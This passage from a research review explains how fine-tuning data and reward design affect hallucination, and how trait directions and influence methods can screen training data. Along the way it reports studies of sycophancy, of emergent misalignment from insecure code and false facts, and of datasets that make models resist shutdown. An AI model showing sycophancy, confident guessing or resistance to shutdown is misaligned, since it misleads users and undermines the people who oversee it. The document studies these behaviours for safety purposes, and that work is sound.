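Kaplan and colleagues attribute these losses to forgetting. To test this, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names. The model learned the country of every invented place. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 points after it learned a million with random codes.

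Interference between similar names explains the difference in damage better than a general habit of guessing or a shortage of storage. "Bergadena" and "Milan" produce similar activations, so a change that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. A habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases, because both datasets trained the model to give answers it could not have known. A shortage of storage should also have affected both.

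The damage increased with the new places' similarity to real cities. Kaplan and colleagues made some names less realistic by replacing parts of them with pieces of code, then measured how closely each group resembled real cities in the starting model. At similarity scores of 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, learning 10,000 places lowered accuracy by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. In their mathematical account, total interference depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old fact, so halving the similarity should help as much as removing three-quarters of the new facts. The account is meant to rank datasets by expected damage, not to predict its size, and a developer can measure the similarity before fine-tuning.

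This is strong evidence about facts the model already knew, but it is little evidence about whether fine-tuning teaches the model to guess, because the starting model reliably answered every test question. A model could forget none of those facts and still make up answers more often when it does not know them.

The training method matters as well as the data. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the model's output probabilities, measured against a copy saved after one pass over known facts. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, gave about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy also fell less when the training data was more typical. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, accuracy on known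 facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the starting model's.

Researchers disagree about when fine-tuning on unknown facts does its damage. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models only on invented biographies. Fine-tuning these models on new people destroyed much of their old knowledge within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new people, so stopping early would not prevent the loss. Mixing in biographies of the original people restored some of the lost knowledge but did not stop the initial drop.

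### When one type of fact is entirely new

The overall share of unknown facts does not show whether they are concentrated in one type of fact. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions. In one run, all the birth years in the fine-tuning set belonged to people the model had never seen, while the other three types of fact were known.

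Accuracy on the birth years of other, known people was 54.9% after training on known facts only, but fell to 25.2% here. Accuracy on death years fell by 3.2 points, and on the other two types of fact by about 1 point each. The average drop over the four types was about 9 points, which greatly understates the drop for birth years.

Larger models showed the same pattern. On the affected type, Qwen3-8B lost 81% of the accuracy it had after training on known facts, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74%. Both lost only 2–3% on the other three types. On questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, they lost 13% and 10%, respectively. The larger models had shorter training than the small one, so these results do not show how the effect changes with size.

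Even a small number of unknown facts did serious damage when the dataset had no known facts of the same type. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 known questions of each of three types and 50 unknown questions of a fourth. Unknown facts make up only 1.6% of the dataset but all of the fourth type. A forecaster should therefore calculate the share of unknown facts separately for each type. The lack of known examples may also explain why accuracy in the PaLM experiment fell so steeply between 50% and 100% unknown.

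The damage also depends on how closely a question's wording matches the fine-tuning data. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested reworded versions about known people. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, but by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. A test that phrases its questions differently from the fine-tuning data could therefore miss most of the damage.

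Some of the lost facts are still in the model. When Dang and colleagues trained on unknown facts and put a small batch of known ones at the end, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy was lower when the same examples were mixed at random. The final batch did not contain the facts in the test, so the model must have still stored them but failed to retrieve them before that batch. Dang and colleagues think that training on unknown facts reduces the model's attention to the name in the question. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed in their models, and reproduced the main results in a simple network with no attention.

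### A test of learned guessing on longer answers

Most real fine-tuning data consist of longer responses that mix known and unknown facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) split such responses into single claims. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and the model to be fine-tuned answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions got an answer that supported it and at most two got an answer that contradicted it. By this test, Qwen 3 4B knew 79.4% of the factual claims in a set of 3,468 responses written by volunteers.

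They then made three versions of the training data, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in each. The versions were meant to differ only in the share of known claims in the answers. After fine-tuning, the model had to write biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims in the biographies it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
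| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Each training run included the same number of refusals, so the fall in the model's own refusals from 214 to 13 is good evidence of learned guessing. Forgetting alone would not explain why a model stops refusing. The explanation from Kang and colleagues fits well. When the training answers contain only known claims, refusals are the main response to unfamiliar subjects in the data. Once half the claims are unknown, many unfamiliar subjects come with confident answers, and increasing the share further changes little.

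The experiment used one model and one dataset, and the answers with fewer known claims were also shorter, which may have affected the results. In a separate test, a similar model trained on known claims recognized more unanswerable questions than a model with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also refused more answerable ones.

### Which effect to forecast

The results from PaLM, Qwen and Llama make it fairly safe to predict that prolonged fine-tuning on unknown facts will lower accuracy on known ones, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Interference between similar facts is the best-supported cause, though some of the loss occurs because the model fails to retrieve facts it still stores. Fewer experiments support the claim that unknown facts also teach a model to guess, but those experiments directly measured whether the model declined to answer. Interference and learned guessing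 can both contribute to hallucination, so a forecaster needs to estimate each effect.

The most useful predictors of accuracy are the share of unknown facts within each type of fact, their similarity to facts the model knows, and the length of training. The guessing rate depends most on the labels on the unknown examples. A company that fine-tunes for two or three passes on data in which 5% of the facts are unknown to the model, spread evenly over many types, should expect little loss of accuracy. The model could still rarely abstain, though, if every unknown question in the data has a confident answer.

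Later training can make a forecast of the guessing rate wrong. Becker and colleagues gave the same biography test to public versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of post-training. The model refused 9 of the 500 requests after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after training on preferences between pairs of responses, and 229 after reinforcement learning.

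## Screening fine-tuning data with the model's activations

Sorting fine-tuning examples into known and unknown facts shows where the data goes beyond what the model knows. But the way responses are written may also encourage hallucination, for instance if they give a precise date and source for everything. Researchers have tried to detect such effects before fine-tuning by running the data through the starting model and examining its activations.

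### Finding a trait direction

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces several thousand numbers for every token, and these numbers are the model's activations. Just as two numbers can specify a point on a map, a token's activations at one layer specify a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that share a property, such as rudeness, often lie further along a particular direction in this space than texts that lack it.

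In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions, which they called persona vectors, for a model's traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the first three traits were evil, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the facts) and hallucination.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used the same approach for hallucination and other traits in Llama-3.2-3B. For each trait they wrote five pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. The model answered 40 questions under each instruction, which gave 400 responses. Another model scored how strongly each response showed the trait, and the researchers discarded responses that had not followed the instruction. They then averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

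trait direction = average for responses that show the trait − average for responses that do not.

Both groups of responses answer the same questions, so subtracting one group's average activations from the other's mostly cancels out differences between topics. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for responses with hallucinations and (2, 6) for those without. The difference is (3, −4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of (0.6, −0.8).

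Researchers can compute a direction from any two groups of responses, so they use steering to check whether it affects the model's behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and found that hallucination was among the traits that steering increased most. But steering changes the activations directly, so its success does not show that training on a particular dataset will have the same effect.

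### Projection difference

A projection measures how far a response lies along the direction. To calculate it, multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. If a training response has activations of (4, 1), its projection is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. If the model's own response to the same prompt has activations of (3, 2), its projection is 0.2. The projection difference for this example is therefore 1.4. For a whole dataset,

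projection difference = average of v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)],

where v is the trait direction, a is a response's average activations, and the dot stands for multiplying and adding as above.

| Example | Training response | Model's own response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

A version that needs less compute, the vector filter, uses only the projection of the training response. It would rank B above A, although the model already responds to B's prompt in much the same way and would learn little from B.

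The scale of a projection difference depends on the model, the layer and the direction, so a difference of 0.75 does not mean that hallucination will rise by 0.75 percentage points. To forecast a rate, a developer would have to fine-tune the model on several datasets, measure how much it hallucinates after each, and fit a relation between projection difference and hallucination rate.

The method also needs a model that can already write coherent responses with and without the trait, so the method can forecast the effects of fine-tuning but cannot help a developer choose a corpus before pretraining begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found usable directions after only 0.22% of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, and these could still steer the finished model. But their similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was only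 about 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction), and the four traits studied did not include hallucination. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that neurons associated with hallucination are present in base models and that instruction tuning largely preserves them. This gives some reason to expect a direction from the starting model to remain relevant after fine-tuning.

### Comparison with influence functions

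Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared projection difference and the vector filter with two slower ways of finding the examples that cause a trait. One of these, influence functions, estimates how the trained model would change if a single training example counted slightly more:

influence = − g(test) · H⁻¹ g(example).

The gradient g(example) describes how the penalty on the training example changes as each parameter changes, and g(test) does the same for a chosen test answer. H describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. A strongly negative result means that giving the example more weight would lower the penalty on the test answer, making the model more likely to produce it.

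If a test answer about revenge mentions privacy law, influence functions may select training examples about law instead of examples that encourage harm. Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, reduces this problem by replacing the loss on the test answer with the answer's projection onto a trait direction.

Kowal and colleagues also derive projection difference from Concept Influence by making rough approximations. They leave out H and the way the parameters connect the training example to the test answer, then replace the remaining gradient with a difference in activations. Projection difference therefore ignores much of what determines how training changes a model. But it needs only the starting model, whereas for the two slower methods they took the test answers from a model they had already fine-tuned on the data.

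| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Test answers from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | not needed |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | not needed |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | needed |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | needed |

The times for the last two methods exclude the calculation of H, which is itself slow.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four datasets on political opinions, medical advice, code and school maths. Half of the responses in each dataset were sound, and the other half were extreme, dangerous, insecure or wrong. Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples with each method, fine-tuned the models again without the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and had another model score the resulting models for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

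Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in most cases. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. For the insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly 10 after training on a selected subset.

Concept Influence worked best for evil in Qwen. Projection difference and the vector filter were competitive on the medical advice and opinions datasets, where the harmful responses resembled the behaviour being measured. They were less reliable on the maths dataset, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference worked best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own responses helped because the starting model was already somewhat sycophantic.

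They also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. This is a useful result on ordinary data, although all the evil scores are very low.

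Kowal and colleagues did not test hallucination. The maths dataset comes closest, since half its responses contain false answers, but they scored the models trained on it only for evil and sycophancy. Their results support using projection to find influential examples, but do not show whether it can predict how often a model will state falsehoods.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to nearly every stage of training in three open models. They found each model's sycophancy direction from 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model chooses between agreeing and disagreeing. They then projected samples of the training data onto that direction and subtracted the average for all the training data they had scored, rather than the value for the model's own responses. A positive number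 therefore means more sycophantic than average.

The table compares these projections with the results of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The last column gives the change in sycophancy on three benchmarks, covering factual questions, opinions and personal advice, in that order.

| Model | Pretraining data | Supervised fine-tuning data | Preference data | Change during preference training (points) |
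|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.069 | +0.025 | +0.025 | −5.4, 0.0, −2.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.077 | +0.052 | +0.066 | +3.3, +2.2, +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −0.034 | +0.014 | +0.001 | −5.8, +7.2, −0.8 |

OLMo had the highest projection for preference data and was the only model whose sycophancy rose on all three benchmarks. But Tülu had the largest single increase, 7.2 points on opinions, even though the projection for its preference data was close to zero. Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons, although the preferred responses had higher projections than the rejected ones in all three models, which would suggest a general increase.

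The projections fit the earlier change from base model to supervised fine-tuning better, but only for some kinds of sycophancy. Fine-tuning data scored higher than pretraining data in every model, and sycophancy rose on the opinion and advice benchmarks. But sycophancy fell in every model on the factual benchmark, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The direction came from opinion questions, so it may not represent sycophancy on factual questions well.

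Style may also affect the projections. The highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. Yang and colleagues treat high projections as suggestive evidence, not proof, that a dataset caused the behaviour.

Reinforcement learning also makes screening difficult. OLMo's largest increase on the opinion benchmark, 11.7 points, came during a final stage of reinforcement learning. The developers released only the prompts and rewards for this stage, so no responses were available to project in advance.

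### What a correlation across purpose-built datasets can show

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, wrote pairs of datasets about real events. One dataset in each pair stated the true outcome and the other stated a false one, such as Britain voting to stay in the European Union in 2016. Before fine-tuning, they projected each dataset onto eight trait directions in Qwen3.6-27B, including one for hallucination. The false datasets scored higher than the true ones on several traits, with the largest difference on hallucination.

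The hallucination direction can therefore detect false statements, at least when the starting model has learned the relevant facts. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured whether fine-tuning led to misalignment, meaning harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. They did not measure whether fine-tuning made the model hallucinate more.

The projections also failed to predict the amount of misalignment. The researchers made two datasets for each of 12 false claims. For the first, they instructed the model writing the responses to assert the false claim. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The first dataset produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, even though both datasets had similar projections on hallucination and most other traits.

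Another experiment used twenty datasets of answers, one for each of five levels of wrongness in four subjects (maths, trivia, cooking and sport), and projected Qwen2.5-7B's activations on them onto a dishonesty direction. Within a subject, the projection generally rose with the level of wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Across all twenty datasets, its correlation with the misalignment measured after fine-tuning was only 0.05. Projections onto the directions for some other traits correlated more strongly with misalignment, at 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism.

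An invented example shows how a measure can rank datasets well within each subject and still fail as a general warning.

| Level of wrongness | Projection, maths | Projection, sport | Rise in hallucination, both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | −0.6 | 5 points |
| Medium | 0.5 | −0.3 | 15 points |
| High | 0.8 | 0.0 | 30 points |

The projection ranks the three datasets in each subject correctly. But a developer who rejected every dataset with a projection above 0.1 would reject the nearly harmless maths dataset and accept the worst sport dataset.

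Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far a model shifted along a trait direction during fine-tuning and how strongly it then showed the trait. That shift is known only after fine-tuning, so it can't be used to predict the trait beforehand. Projection difference could be, but its correlation with the later trait would be weak evidence of predictive value if the datasets were built to contain different amounts of the trait. Almost any measure that rises with the number of false answers, including the count itself, would do well on such datasets. A stronger test would use ordinary datasets, record the prediction before training, and compare it with simpler predictors such as the share of unknown facts.

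A dataset's effect can also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a model with 32 billion parameters. Training on insecure code moved the model along a misaligned persona direction when they used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), but not when they updated all the parameters on the same data. Projection difference would give the same result in both cases, because it depends only on the data and the starting model.

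### Having a language model read the data

A simpler method, which requires no access to activations, is to show the dataset to a language model and ask what effects training on it will have. In February 2026, *From Data to Behavior* reported that neither leading models nor people could effectively identify the signals that cause unintended behaviour. A November study with newer models had better results.

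In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to create 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the data would not expect. One contains answers to everyday questions, but training on it makes a model apologize repetitively when criticized. For 64 of the datasets, they asked machine-learning researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the resulting behaviour from a list of eight.

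Many datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours, so there are two ways to score the answers.

| Reader | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was designed to cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |

The 86% overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol understood individual datasets. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the model would resist being shut down. 67% of the datasets did cause this, so someone who gave that answer every time would be right more often than the researchers were. The 57% is more informative, and is still far above chance.

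These datasets are harder to judge than most, because the search favoured data with unexpected effects. The list of eight answers made the task easier than screening real data, where a developer has no such list. In a separate test on the whole collection, a model could suggest four possible effects for each dataset, and for 19% of the datasets none of its suggestions matched. Larger models were not always better at the task.

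None of the eight behaviours was hallucination, and Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues did not test trait directions on the same datasets, so the study does not show which method would forecast hallucination better. A reader can explain its prediction and notice problems for which nobody has prepared a direction, but it needs the right instructions. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had GPT-4o look for harmful content, it flagged at most 1.25% of the responses in any of their false-fact datasets, because false claims about a referendum are not harmful in the usual sense.

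For hallucination, a developer could instead ask the reader to look for false statements and for confident answers to obscure questions. But the reader cannot tell from the text alone which facts the starting model lacks. A strong reader may know when a small company opened even if the starting model has never encountered that company, so the developer still has to ask the starting model the questions.

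### Whether hallucination is a single trait

Projecting data onto one hallucination direction assumes that different hallucinations share something inside the model. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) supports this assumption, reporting that a simple difference between averages separates hallucinated answers from correct ones. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B, steering along this difference changed the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions steadily in both directions, while steering along ten random directions had no consistent effect.

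But a direction that separates right from wrong answers may differ from one found by instructing a model to invent details. A model told to make up a birthday is following an instruction and may know the real date, whereas DeepSeek-V3 probably did not know Adam Kalai's birthday and guessed.

Several studies distinguish hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) singles out answers that conflict with what the model knows. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that recur under every wording of a question from errors that disappear when the question is reworded. An error that disappears suggests that the model has stored the answer. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) found that errors from missing knowledge left a distinct pattern in the activations of a model with 124 million parameters. Errors in which the model drifted because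 the context was weak were hard to tell from errors in which it followed the wrong meaning of an ambiguous context.

Studies of models that process images also show that a single direction can miss much of the hallucination behaviour, though text-only models may differ. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied descriptions of objects that are not in a picture. Intervening on one average-difference direction in each relevant component changed the hallucination rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points when scaling the same components as a whole. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) uses a separate direction for each of two kinds of hallucination.

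A trait may not have a single correct direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), directions for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge had little similarity to a direction built specifically for sycophancy, yet they reduced sycophancy 68% as much in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Two developers could therefore find different directions that both steer a model successfully but give different projections for the same dataset. Hallucination may be especially difficult to capture. When Karny and colleagues gave their model prompts that asked for a trait to different degrees, the hallucination direction tracked the differences notably weakly, which they attribute to the trait's complexity.

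To forecast the guessing rate, a developer could build a narrower direction from questions that the starting model cannot answer. They would take its average activations when it gives a false answer and subtract its average activations when it abstains. If the model says "I don't know" when asked what year a small company opened, and the training response is "1987", the training response should lie much further along this direction than the model's own. That difference would correctly indicate that the example encourages guessing. If the model already guesses "1992", the two responses should have similar projections, and training on the example will do little to increase guessing.

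An activation direction for guessing would not detect whether the fine-tuning data interferes with similar facts the model already knows, so the developer would have to predict the loss of accuracy separately.

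## How rewards for guessing change the forecast

Two models can know about the same amount and still give very different numbers of false answers. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
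| Right answers | 24% | 22% |
| False answers | 75% | 26% |
| Abstentions | 1% | 52% |
| Guessing rate | 99% | 33% |
| Errors among attempted answers | 76% | 54% |

The newer model gave about a third as many false answers as the older one because it abstained on half of the questions, but most of the answers it did give were still wrong. The two models may differ in more than their post-training, so this comparison can't show what caused the change. Several later experiments changed only the reward.

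### Why abstaining never wins under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model assigns its best guess a probability p of being right, the expected score is p points for guessing and zero for abstaining. As long as the question has a right answer, some guess has a probability above zero, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that abstaining is never the best choice. On 3,650 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guesses will get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, and will rank above one that always abstains.

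"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveys how ten influential benchmarks treated abstentions as of June 2025. Nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3–4 to unhelpful answers and 5–6 to fair answers with some factual errors, so an abstention could score lower than a hallucination. The survey predates AA-Omniscience, a benchmark released later that year that deducts points for wrong answers.

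A benchmark affects a model only through how its developer uses it. The developer may release the version that scores highest, or use the benchmark's scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward affects the model more directly, and rewarding only correctness is standard when developers train models to reason about maths and code.

### How rewards for correctness damage calibration

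Rewarding a model for correct answers would worsen its calibration. This could explain why GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, though OpenAI's 2023 charts don't show the cause. Suppose a model gives option A a 40% chance of being right and B, C and D 20% each. With one point per correct answer, it would average 0.40 points per question by always picking A, but only 0.28 by picking each option in proportion to its chance of being right. Training therefore pushes the probability of answering A towards 100%, although A is still right only 40% of the time.

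Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how rewarding only correctness affects the confidence that a model states in words. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions paired with passages, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. On these questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.37, mainly because the model became more accurate. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and the gap grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

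### The penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

A test can make abstention worthwhile by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, the expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To set this threshold at a chosen confidence t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t).

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
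|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question, as some national exams have done. They mistakenly give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. Any penalty above 1/364 of a point is enough to discourage blind guesses at birthdays, which have a 1/365 chance of being right. Discouraging blind guesses on true-or-false questions takes a penalty of more than 1 point.

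The same reasoning works for any three scores:

threshold = (score for abstaining − score for a wrong answer) ÷ (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer).

Stating a penalty in the prompt had little effect on already-trained models. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. Even at the highest penalty, when answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and answered more than 10% incorrectly. The rewards used in training predicted these models' guessing better than the stated penalties did.

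### Training the same model with different rewards

The clearest evidence that rewards change how often a model guesses comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained two models by reinforcement learning on the same questions but with different rewards. The two-way reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without access to documents. The abstentions and guessing rates are calculated from the published figures.

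| Model and reward | Right | False | Abstentions | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-way | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 16% |

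Each model had the same pretraining corpus in all three of its rows, but its error share varied by a factor of three to five. A forecast based on the corpus alone could not have predicted this variation.

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered Llama's share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and Qwen's by 10, a loss of about a third of Qwen's right answers. Some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses. For each right answer lost, Llama gave between seven and eight fewer false answers, and Qwen gave about six fewer.

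Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two rewards fixed. These results are for Llama answering one set of questions with documents to consult. The thresholds come from the formula above.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | False | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

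Abstentions rose with the threshold, as the formula predicts. The first increase cut false answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points, but the second cut false answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) also found that adjusting the reward for abstention controls this trade-off, and that larger models lost fewer right answers under moderate rewards.

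The same pattern appears on maths problems when the penalty for errors changes instead. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with penalties from 0 to 10. With no penalty, the model answered 11.4% of problems wrongly and hardly ever abstained. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered right answers by only about 1 point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.4% of problems and solved only about 63%.

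Very high penalties can stop a model from answering at all. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training but on only 10% by step 300. The guessing rate therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses the collapse into constant abstention. A model that always abstains gets the same reward every time, so the training algorithm has nothing to learn from.

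### Unanswerable questions in the training data

A reward for abstaining has no effect if the training data contain no questions on which the model should abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of which had answers. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of unanswerable maths problems, down from 30%. The other three models also declined less often.

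They then had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to these. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the same model declined 85% of the unanswerable maths problems. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, even though it had trained only on maths.

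| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Only answerable problems | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable maths problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Solved primary-school maths problems | 90% | 85% |
| Solved 2023 competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The 99% may overstate how well the model recognizes what it doesn't know. All the answerable test questions were about maths, so the experiment did not measure how often the model would decline factual questions it could answer. A manual check of the training data also found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had not produced a proper unanswerable problem.

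The share of problems that had to be replaced depended on the model. Replacing 1% made little difference to any of them. Replacing 10% was enough for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but a maths model with 1.5 billion needed 30%. At 50%, one of the larger models lost about 10 points of accuracy on answerable problems.

### One model for every threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, so researchers have tried to train one model that follows the threshold given in the prompt. Early attempts mostly failed. The abstention rate of Mohamadi and colleagues' single model changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for their separately trained models.

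*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced an earlier failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers are abstentions and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so abstentions score +1 and wrong answers −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which gives the same scores. The model therefore can't learn from such groups that errors are more serious under the larger penalty.

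He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training, because very large penalties would otherwise dominate it. They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 maths and reading questions, with a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%.

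This shows clear control over guessing, but accuracy was 81%, below the requested 90%. The formula guarantees the requested accuracy only if the model's confidence is accurate and training finds the best policy. A forecaster also needs to know the training algorithm, because the same written reward had almost no effect with one algorithm and a large effect with another.

### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

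Another approach lets the model answer every question but rewards it for stating how likely the answer is to be right. Damani and colleagues used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 100% earns −0.40 on average, 0% earns zero, and 30% earns 0.09. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance.

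With this reward, the gap between confidence and accuracy on the training questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when the reward was for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On the six other sets of questions, the gap was still 0.21, so the model remained badly calibrated on unfamiliar material. Its responses were more than twice as long because they included a discussion of uncertainty before the number. Leaving out this discussion restored most of the speed and raised the gap on the training questions only to 0.09.

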